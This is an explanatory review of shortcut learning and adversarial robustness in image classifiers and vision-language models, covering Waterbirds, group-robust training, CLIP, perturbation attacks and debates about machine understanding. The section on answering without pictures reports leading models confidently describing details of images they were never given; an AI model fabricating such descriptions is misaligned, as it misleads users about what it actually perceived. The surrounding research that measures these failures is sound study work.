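Adversarial training needs a precise description of the changes to guard against. A limit on how much each pixel can change describes small perturbations, but no similar formula describes replacing a lake with a forest in an image's background. The most direct remedy for a spurious correlation is to train on data that doesn't contain it.

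Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how much this helps. They trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures, and varied the share of each kind of bird that had the "wrong" background. The table shows the accuracy in each group:

| Share with the wrong background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
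|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% (as in the original) | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

When backgrounds are balanced, they make almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy is still about 14 points lower on waterbirds than on landbirds, probably because the training set contains far fewer waterbirds or because they are harder to recognise. The background therefore explains most, but not all, of the low accuracy on waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't separate the two causes.

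The network in the bottom row was trained on Waterbirds pictures in which no bird appeared on the wrong background, yet it correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. It would have got 0% if it had used only the background, so it must have used the birds to some extent.

Researchers who can't make new pictures can discard existing ones until the groups are equal. The smallest group in the original Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so this would leave 224 out of 4,795.

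### Worst-group training

Sagawa and colleagues kept all the pictures and changed the objective instead. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of max over *g* of E[ L(θ, x, y) | *g* ],

where *g* is a combination of bird and background. It resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses the hardest group instead of the hardest change to a picture. Someone has to label the background of every training picture, but the network doesn't need those labels afterwards.

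The method has little to work with if the network memorises its training set. Once every training picture has the right label and almost no loss, the worst group has almost no loss either. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by ending training early. These are the accuracies on Waterbirds:

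| | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, worst group | Worst-group training, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits every picture | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Heavy penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

On Waterbirds, the new objective helped without restraint and helped more with it. Adding restraint to ordinary training makes it much worse, because a network that can't fit every image fits the 56 waterbirds on land poorly. On photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the spurious attribute was gender, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group without restraint. With restraint, the new objective scored between 86% and 89%.

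Classifiers also generalise worse on small groups. With the heavy penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, so that training gives more weight to groups with few examples. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,498.

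### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) describes a method that requires much less computation. It trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of pictures in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold.

Suppose the frozen layers supply two features, the background (+1 for water, −1 for land) and the bird's appearance (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird). A positive weighted total means "waterbird". If ordinary training has given the background a weight of 3 and the bird a weight of 1, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so it is misclassified as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so retraining might lower its weight to 0.2 and raise the bird's to 2 without changing the features.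 The same picture then scores −0.2 + 2 = 1.8 and is classified correctly.

When Le and colleagues applied this to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82% for a ResNet-18 and from 66% to 86% for a vision transformer. The ResNet-18 result nearly matches the 83% they got by training the whole network on balanced backgrounds. Since the last layer can only reweight what earlier layers pass to it, the frozen layers must already have represented the birds well, but the original last layer gave those features too little weight.

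It's less clear when the networks learned that feature. They had all been trained first on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they might have learned it there and kept it while training on Waterbirds. If so, the result would be weaker evidence about what a network learns from biased data alone.

The retrained classifier also still uses the background. Le and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that each unit in the last hidden layer responded to, and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the background. Retraining set about half of the ResNet-18's last-layer weights to zero, yet the average background share only fell from 0.45 to 0.42. Heatmaps are a rough guide to what a unit responds to, but this suggests that retraining works more by finding a better combination of mixed features than by removing the spurious ones.

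Removing those features can reduce accuracy if they are entangled with core ones. Le and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Cutting the connections that seemed to detect the patches lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%.

Last-layer retraining also can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that important attributes are sometimes lost this way. They retrained a classifier on features selected from every layer and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. Last-layer retraining still needs a group-balanced set of pictures, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023)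 notes, so someone must know what the shortcut is.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, whereas ordinary photographs may have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), built a dataset with two. Each picture in UrbanCars shows a city car or a country car, with a background and a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both stopped matching:

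| Training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Worst-group, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Labelling one shortcut made the network rely more on the other because of how the groups work. Among city cars on country roads, 95% still have a city object next to them, so using the object is a very effective way to raise accuracy in that group.

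The last column is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. When neither cue matched, ordinary training classified only about 28% of pictures correctly, compared with about 40% for worst-group training with one label. Partial labels moved errors around but also reduced the worst of them.

Some methods try to do without labels. They train a network briefly, assume that its mistakes are the pictures where the shortcut fails, and give those pictures extra weight in a second round of training. On UrbanCars, networks learned the background first and the object slightly later, so the outcome depended on when the first round ended. After one pass through the data, one such method cut the accuracy loss from a mismatched background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a mismatched object to 13.3. After two passes, the figures were 23.3 and 5.3.

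Li and colleagues also found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They report that training on repainted pictures, which discourages reliance on texture, strengthened this shortcut. The watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference amounts to three pictures, which is much weaker evidence than the results from UrbanCars.

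Their own remedy is to train a separate last layer for each known shortcut, on pictures altered to disrupt that shortcut, and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets. On UrbanCars, the three losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires a list of the shortcuts, though not a label for every picture.

Stojnić and colleagues got the opposite result with the faint traces that cameras and compression leave in images. They added a layer to trained networks that altered the features until a classifier could no longer predict the compression setting from them. The networks also became less sensitive to resizing and to the type of camera, although the procedure targeted neither. Blurring and recolouring the images during training had a similarly broad effect, and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

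They present this as contradicting the 2023 result, but the two are probably compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so a network may detect all three with the same features and lose them together. A street and a fire hydrant look little alike, so a network that can't use one can still use the other. If this is right, removing one shortcut makes a network rely less on others that depend on the same features and may make it rely more on those that don't, though neither team tested this directly.

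### Whether resistance to small changes helps against shortcuts

Adversarial training doesn't discourage a network from using a lake to identify a bird, because a small perturbation can't hide the lake. It might even make the network rely more on the lake, by discouraging the use of fine feather details that also identify the bird. A small perturbation can probably disguise camera traces, however, so adversarial training should discourage their use. These are inferences from how the method works, not measured results.

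Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, where they tested the same methods against both shortcuts and adversarial attacks. One method, which inserts a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and the classifier, raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 12.5% to 20.2% and was often the better choice under stronger attacks. A single change to training can therefore help a little with both problems. But these networks weren't adversarially trained, and they still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land, so the study provides little evidence about whether resistance to perturbations itself protects against shortcuts.

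## Vision-language models: whether scale and language remove the problem

Many of the classifiers described so far learned from ImageNet or smaller datasets, where the way people collected the pictures can tie a background to a label. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have the advantages of larger datasets and captions. A few hundred million pictures from the web should include ducks on roads, on plates and in cartoons as well as on lakes, which would weaken the link between water and "duck". Captions could also help a network represent the bird and its surroundings separately, because a caption such as "a duck crossing a road" mentions both, while a class label identifies only the duck.

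### CLIP under distribution shift

The first strong evidence for this hope came from CLIP. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network that had learned from ImageNet's labels and had the same accuracy on ImageNet's own validation pictures:

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The 2019 replication of ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
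| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Artistic renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because researchers chose those photographs because they had fooled a very similar network. But CLIP also more than doubled the ResNet's scores on ObjectNet, sketches and renditions.

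Some of this advantage came from not having trained on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The classifier had evidently learned patterns that help on ImageNet but not on the shifted sets. Captions don't seem to be essential to the advantage. DINOv3, which learned its features without text, beats these CLIP scores on sketches and ObjectNet, though it is a newer and much larger network.

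In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) dispute how much the comparison proves. The shifted test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, but CLIP learned from different pictures and may rely on different spurious features. To look for these, they sorted animal photographs by background. For each species they kept two backgrounds, such as snow and grass for polar bears, where a CLIP network was much less accurate on the second than on the first. CLIP networks of several designs, trained on several datasets, lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds, while ImageNet networks lost much less. Larger networks and better-filtered training data reduced the loss.

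This test is also biased, but in the opposite direction, because its backgrounds were chosen based on a CLIP network's failures. Each kind of network does worst on the test built partly from its own errors. This is consistent with the view that varied data replaces one set of accidental correlations with another, but it doesn't show which set does more harm.

In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for such correlations without guessing them in advance. A program captions every picture in a collection, then compares how often a word appears in the captions of a network's top search results with how often it appears overall. When they searched a collection of face photographs for "person" with AIMv2, another network that scores pictures against text, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results than in the whole collection. Every photograph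 showed a person, so the query gave no reason to favour Asian women. The difference was 16.8 points in a second collection, so the effect was not limited to one dataset. For one CLIP network, the differences in the two collections were 5.7 and 4.8 points.

Some other weaknesses of ordinary classifiers also persist in vision-language models. Networks trained by CLIP's method respond to the type of camera that took an image, and the images that CLIP matches to a description vary in nearly every direction of image space.

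### More pictures and larger networks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered photographs in ways that people can see but easily ignore, such as by shifting the colours or overlaying a pattern of shapes, and also used artistic renditions. For each network, they measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that it mislabelled after the change.

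This failure rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But these figures mix the two effects, because larger networks usually learn from more pictures. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the drop was 0.46 points for pictures and 12.5 points for weights. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures would then lower the failure rate by only about 2 points, instead of the 13 that the first fit implies. With 36 networks, the split between the two effects is uncertain, but most of the benefit seems to be associated with network size.

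The choice of pictures also matters. The largest version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected pictures. Two networks similar to CLIP nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many. Most CLIP networks did worse than the amount of data would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of web captions and pictures. For a given CLIP design, though, more data almost always helped. The comparison also puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because the test was based largely on ImageNet. Many of the other networks had trained on ImageNet's labels, while CLIP had to match photographs to class names without further training.

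It is unclear how much the training objective matters. Average failure rates were 27.9% for networks trained to match pictures with text, 28.4% for those trained without labels or captions, and 34.3% for those trained on labels. Zimmerli and colleagues call the objective decisive in their summary but say in their conclusion that its effect is limited. The averages don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the networks trained on labels had also seen far fewer pictures.

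Even under the heaviest pattern of shapes, six people labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly, while the best networks still missed about 13% of the pictures that people recognised. A ResNet-50 came close to human accuracy after extra training on such patterns, and the improvement carried over to new shapes and rotations but not to new colours. Jo and Bengio had suspected a similar limit in networks trained on filtered pictures.

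### Small perturbations and longer reasoning

None of those changes followed a gradient, so they are little evidence about adversarial examples in the strict sense. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results on such examples for models that answer questions about pictures. These models typically have an image encoder, often CLIP's, that turns the picture into features, and a language model that takes in those features along with the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built this way, scored 0% on a standard set of questions about photographs when a gradient attack altered the photographs, so learning from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures had not made CLIP's encoder robust. A version whose encoder had some adversarial training scored 23%, and one with adversarial training at every stage scored 61%.

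These models can also spend more computation on each answer by writing out their reasoning first. By McDonald and colleagues' account, OpenAI researchers had found that this helped the o1 model resist many attacks made of text, but that the success rate of attacks on pictures only fell from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if training has already made the model able to interpret attacked pictures. They tested five models on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, within an L-infinity limit of 16/255, to fool a different set of models:

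| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, robust encoder | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial training throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion weights | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
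| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

(The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.)

On attacked pictures, only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly from reasoning. However, the three LLaVA models differ less than this suggests, because their gains were 13, 19 and 22 pictures. The result is clearer for the two large models, where reasoning recovered very little of what they had lost.

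A second experiment counted the PGD steps needed to make a model name the wrong shape, colour or texture. The researchers lengthened the prompt by repeating a correct description of the object up to five times and telling the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. At a perturbation limit of 64/255, the longer prompt raised the average from 6 steps to 7 for ordinary LLaVA-1.5 and from 25 to 63 for the most robust version. The description contained the right answer, so the experiment measured whether an attacked model still follows instructions, not whether it recognises the object. At the same limit, one attack on the most robust version visibly turned a football into a cube, which arguably changes the right answer.

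### When expectation overrides the picture

Language brings a new kind of shortcut. Nearly every dog in the training images and text has four legs, so a model asked how many legs a dog has can answer "four" once it recognises the dog. This gives almost the same training loss as counting the legs in the image.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds, then asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had. Average accuracy was 2.12%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions, average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of all answers would have been right for the familiar version. The models made no errors on a set of unaltered pictures.

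The encoders seem to preserve information about the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the encoders' output, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. That figure may overstate what the encoders represent, because an image editor had added the legs and its traces could have helped the classifier. Removing the background raised average accuracy across the seven kinds of picture to 38.14%, which suggests that familiar surroundings help trigger the usual answer. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the difficulty may lie in the pictures.

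The *CounterCount* test gives a cleaner comparison with people. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and asked four-option questions about both pictures in each pair.

| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
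| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

When models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors more evenly. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with added ones. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added.

The human figures are somewhat inflated. Each is the majority answer of 25 people, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures had unusual counts, so they knew to expect them. But this explains little of the gap between people and models. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy on altered pictures rose to just 53.8%.

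The main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points across all 16 models, while replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Models therefore seem to give the usual answer more because they recognise the animal in the picture than because they read its name. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but the best of the 16 scored only 64.6%.

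Both tests use artificial pictures of things that rarely occur. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses misleading scenes that are mostly real photographs, such as stools that look like mushrooms, and pairs each with a similar picture without the misleading cue. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on visual illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 86.5% to 54.8% on scenes with a mirror. The researchers had removed some of the pairs that two small models could solve, so these drops are probably larger than they would be for a random sample of such scenes.

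### Right answers without a picture

A model that can answer from expectation may not need the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the questions from six widely used benchmarks without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. On a separate set of questions with no pictures attached, leading models described details of the non-existent picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time.

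The 70–80% figure is not corrected for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its accuracy above that level, or (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25). Guessing would inflate the uncorrected ratio even more on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 50%.

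Even so, the questions evidently contain strong clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how people or programs wrote the questions, just as an image classifier can learn which camera took the pictures.

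This is a finding about benchmarks, and it doesn't show that models ignore pictures. A model that can guess the most likely answer without the picture could still check that guess against the picture. The same study contains evidence that models do use pictures. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. A model that ignored the pictures would mostly repeat its wrong answers and score close to zero on these. With the pictures, the three models scored between 67% and 73%.

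On microscopy questions, by contrast, the three models scored between 15% and 23% after the same filtering, about what they would get by guessing among five options. The filter also removes easy questions, so these scores don't prove that the pictures were useless to the models, but they do show that how much a model relies on a picture depends on the subject.

*CounterCount* changes the picture but keeps the question, which tests more directly whether models use the image. A model that ignored the picture would give the same answer for the original and altered versions. The average of 49.5% on altered pictures therefore means that the models often use the picture, but that expectations also often override it.

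### Newer models and questions about several pictures

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tests some of the newest models on questions meant to require several pictures, such as what has changed between two photographs. Cho, Lee and colleagues checked 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks and found that a single picture was enough to settle 21.2% of them, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. The 3.0% is far lower than the *Mirage* results might suggest, because text can make one answer more likely without settling it.

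Cho and colleagues kept the questions that need more than one picture and manually checked 400 that were especially hard for open models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9% on these 400, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%.

On the full test, models of similar size have improved quickly. Three successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights scored 40.7%, 47.4% and 65.7%. The third-generation model also beat a first-generation model with 32 billion weights, which scored 50.2%.

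The tendency to answer from one picture has weakened but not disappeared. Cho and colleagues recorded each model's answers when it was given only one of the pictures, then checked whether its wrong answers when given all of them matched any of those single-picture answers. For the oldest of the three Qwen models, 84.6% matched, compared with 46.2% for wrong options picked at random. For the newest, 75.4% matched, compared with 48.8% at random.

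Part of the cause may be that the reward these models receive late in training depends only on the final answer. A correct answer based on one picture gets the same reward as one that combines several, so the training does not discourage relying on a single picture. Cho and colleagues changed how the reward is distributed within an answer. For each word, they compared the probability the model gave it with all the pictures visible and with only the most helpful one visible, and gave more weight to words that depended on several pictures. This raised the score of the newest of the three Qwen models from 65.7% to 70.6%, while a standard method with the same data reached 66.7%.

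Progress on odd counts is harder to establish. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0% on the extra legs and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on *CounterCount*, but *CounterCount* offers four options and includes easier subjects. The 16 models tested on it averaged 82% on buildings with oddities such as too many chimneys, but only 20% on insects and other crawling creatures. The results above give no sign that scale alone has helped against small perturbations. The largest models McDonald and colleagues attacked had 72 and 90 billion weights, and both lost more than half their accuracy to perturbations designed for other models.

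## Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

A network that labels a cat a dog because of a change nobody can see doesn't seem to know what a cat is, and researchers sometimes say so outright. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, describe networks that played Atari video games at least as well as people but did far worse when objects moved by a few pixels. They take this as proof that the networks didn't understand the objects. Whether the same inference holds for image classifiers depends on what "understanding" means and on how people respond to comparable changes.

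### Three things "understanding" can mean

Someone who understands the category "duck" might be able to do any of these things:

- sort ducks from other things correctly in many conditions, such as in woods, in drawings and in bad light;
- base that sorting on the properties that make something a duck, and not on things that merely tend to accompany ducks;
- explain why something is a duck and act on that knowledge, for example by expecting it to swim.

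A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Young children can sort ducks well before they can explain much about them. A zoologist with poor eyesight could explain ducks well but fail to recognise one across a pond. A classifier that relies on the lake in the background can sort ducks well as long as the images show them on lakes.

Accuracy scores measure how well a classifier sorts images under the conditions tested. A score of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 applies only to pictures like those in that dataset. Robust accuracy and tests with sketches or new backgrounds cover a wider range of conditions.

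To find out which properties a classifier uses, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed, for example by pasting a waterbird onto a forest background. These tests show which properties affect the label, but not whether the classifier treats any of them as what *makes* something a duck. People looking at photographs also have to rely on clues, because what makes a bird a duck is roughly its ancestry, which no photograph shows, and even a bill is only a very reliable clue to it. A reasonable standard for understanding pictures is therefore whether the classifier relies on core features such as the bill.

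An ordinary classifier returns only scores, so no test can show that it explains its labels or acts on them. Vision-language models can give reasons, but a fluent reason is weak evidence of understanding, because leading models have described images they were never given.

### The argument from fragility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who understands a category doesn't change their answer when something irrelevant to the category changes.
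2. Image classifiers do change their answers in response to such changes.
3. So image classifiers don't understand the categories.

How much this argument proves depends on what "understand" means. If it means sorting correctly in all conditions, the first premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that classifiers make mistakes in some conditions, which nobody disputes. If it means being able to explain a category, the first premise is false, because the zoologist with poor eyesight may well change their answer when the light changes.

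The argument is more interesting if "understand" means relying on core features. A small perturbation or a new background leaves the core features in place, so a classifier that relied only on them would keep its answer. If the answer changes, something else must have outweighed them, but the classifier may still use them. Even the Waterbirds network trained without any birds on the wrong background used the birds to some extent.

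The word "irrelevant" also needs some care, because the setting can be good evidence of a duck when a photograph is blurred, even though it is not part of what makes something a duck. The first premise is plausible only for clear views, where the core features are enough to determine the answer.

### How small perturbations affect people

If people who understand cats also change their answers in response to adversarial perturbations, the first premise is false even for clear views. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Because nobody can compute gradients through a brain, they attacked ten ImageNet networks at once and relied on the perturbations transferring to people. They first gave each network an extra initial layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Each perturbation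 changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and people could see the changes.

Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations turned upside down. The upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to create them, while the upside-down versions changed those networks' labels on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. This was true for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

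In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the label the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The effect was small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that human accuracy fell by less than 10% compared with unaltered pictures. The same pictures generally didn't fool people who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to work, may correct the error. They also mention that people may be fooled by other adversarial examples, which attacks on networks don't find.

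An enlarged version of the same team later used smaller changes and removed the time limit, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper also reports one experiment with brief viewing, but its numbers of participants match those from 2018 exactly, so it is probably the same data and not a replication. In one of the new experiments, about 390 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. With a photograph of an omelette, for instance, one copy might have a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which copy looked more like a cat and, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck. Someone who simply preferred the cleaner copy would give the same answer to both questions, so this design rules out that explanation.

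When the attack changed the images by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy it predicted 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With the same changes, a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time. The attack didn't directly target either the people or this network, so the comparison is fairly even. Across all the sizes tested, up to 16 steps, people were about 5 to 7 points above chance. Some participants may not have been paying attention, which would lower people's scores a little.

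These results show that people are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, but not that the perturbations make them misclassify clear pictures. People made few errors when they labelled single pictures with changes of 16 steps. With changes of 32 steps and no time limit, they mistook cats for dogs or dogs for cats 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbations may have hidden important details. The first premise is therefore too strict. A weaker version, that people who understand a category *rarely* change their answer to a clear picture, is consistent with this evidence.

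### Changes that people can't see

However, people's resistance to adversarial perturbations isn't always a sign of understanding. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) notes that some famous perturbations are too small to change any pixel value on an ordinary screen. A person who sees the same picture before and after will give the same answer regardless of what they know about pandas, so the unchanged answer reflects the limits of screens and eyesight and is little evidence of understanding.

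Dujmović and colleagues reply that visual acuity can't be the main difference between people and networks, since networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can easily see. They are right about networks' failures in general, which also include failures on unfamiliar backgrounds. But the point about eyesight still holds for the smallest perturbations. Larger ones, such as those of 16 steps that hardly affected people's labels, are a better test of the first premise, because people can often see them and still aren't misled.

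### Whether the changes are irrelevant

The second premise is that the changes are irrelevant to the category. If networks use real patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a perturbation changes some of the evidence, and a network's response to it isn't arbitrary. Buckner (2020) develops this objection in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, using a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

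Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People expect future emeralds to be green, but it is hard to justify this without assuming the answer. W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner observes that this gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think that the patterns they don't notice are useless. A network may have found different patterns that also continue to hold.

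Many birds, for comparison, have an extra type of colour receptor, so they can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. If someone altered only those colours, a person would see no change, but a bird might, with good reason, respond quite differently to the plumage.

A pattern can predict something, though, without being a property of it. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but the lens produces it. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees set off migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. Buckner had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. The patterns that networks use might be real properties, like the hidden colours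 of plumage, or artefacts, like the aura, and we can't tell which from a network's high accuracy.

One of the two tests Buckner suggests is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. The evidence is mixed because attacks transfer well between network designs but poorly between training methods, which suggests that some of the patterns depend on the training.

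The other test is to intervene. Medication might stop the aura without changing the forest. Editing a photograph's pixels never changes the animal, whether the edit affects a faint ripple or the whole outline, so the intervention has to be on the animal itself. One could dye or trim a dog's fur, photograph it again, and see whether the pattern changes as a real property of the coat would.

Even if the patterns are real, the objection only partly defends the classifier. If a creature could see everything a network responds to, then in a photograph of a cat perturbed towards "dog" it would see a cat's outline, ears and whiskers, together with a faint pattern that usually goes with dogs. It would have good reason to find the picture odd but little reason to be sure that it shows a dog, yet networks often are sure in such cases. The objection can therefore justify using the pattern as one clue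 among several in ordinary photographs, but not letting it override all the visible evidence. It also doesn't apply to perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fool a network without carrying any information about the class.

Buckner adds that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" shows, because someone made it artificially. That is plausible for a fooling image that started as static, but much less so for a slightly altered photograph of an animal, which still shows the animal that stood in front of the camera.

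### Guessing the machine's label

Fooling images look like nothing in particular, but a network can confidently label one a "bagel". Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could see what the network was responding to. They showed participants 48 of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, each with two labels, the network's own and another picked at random from the set. Participants had to guess which label the network had given, and they were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

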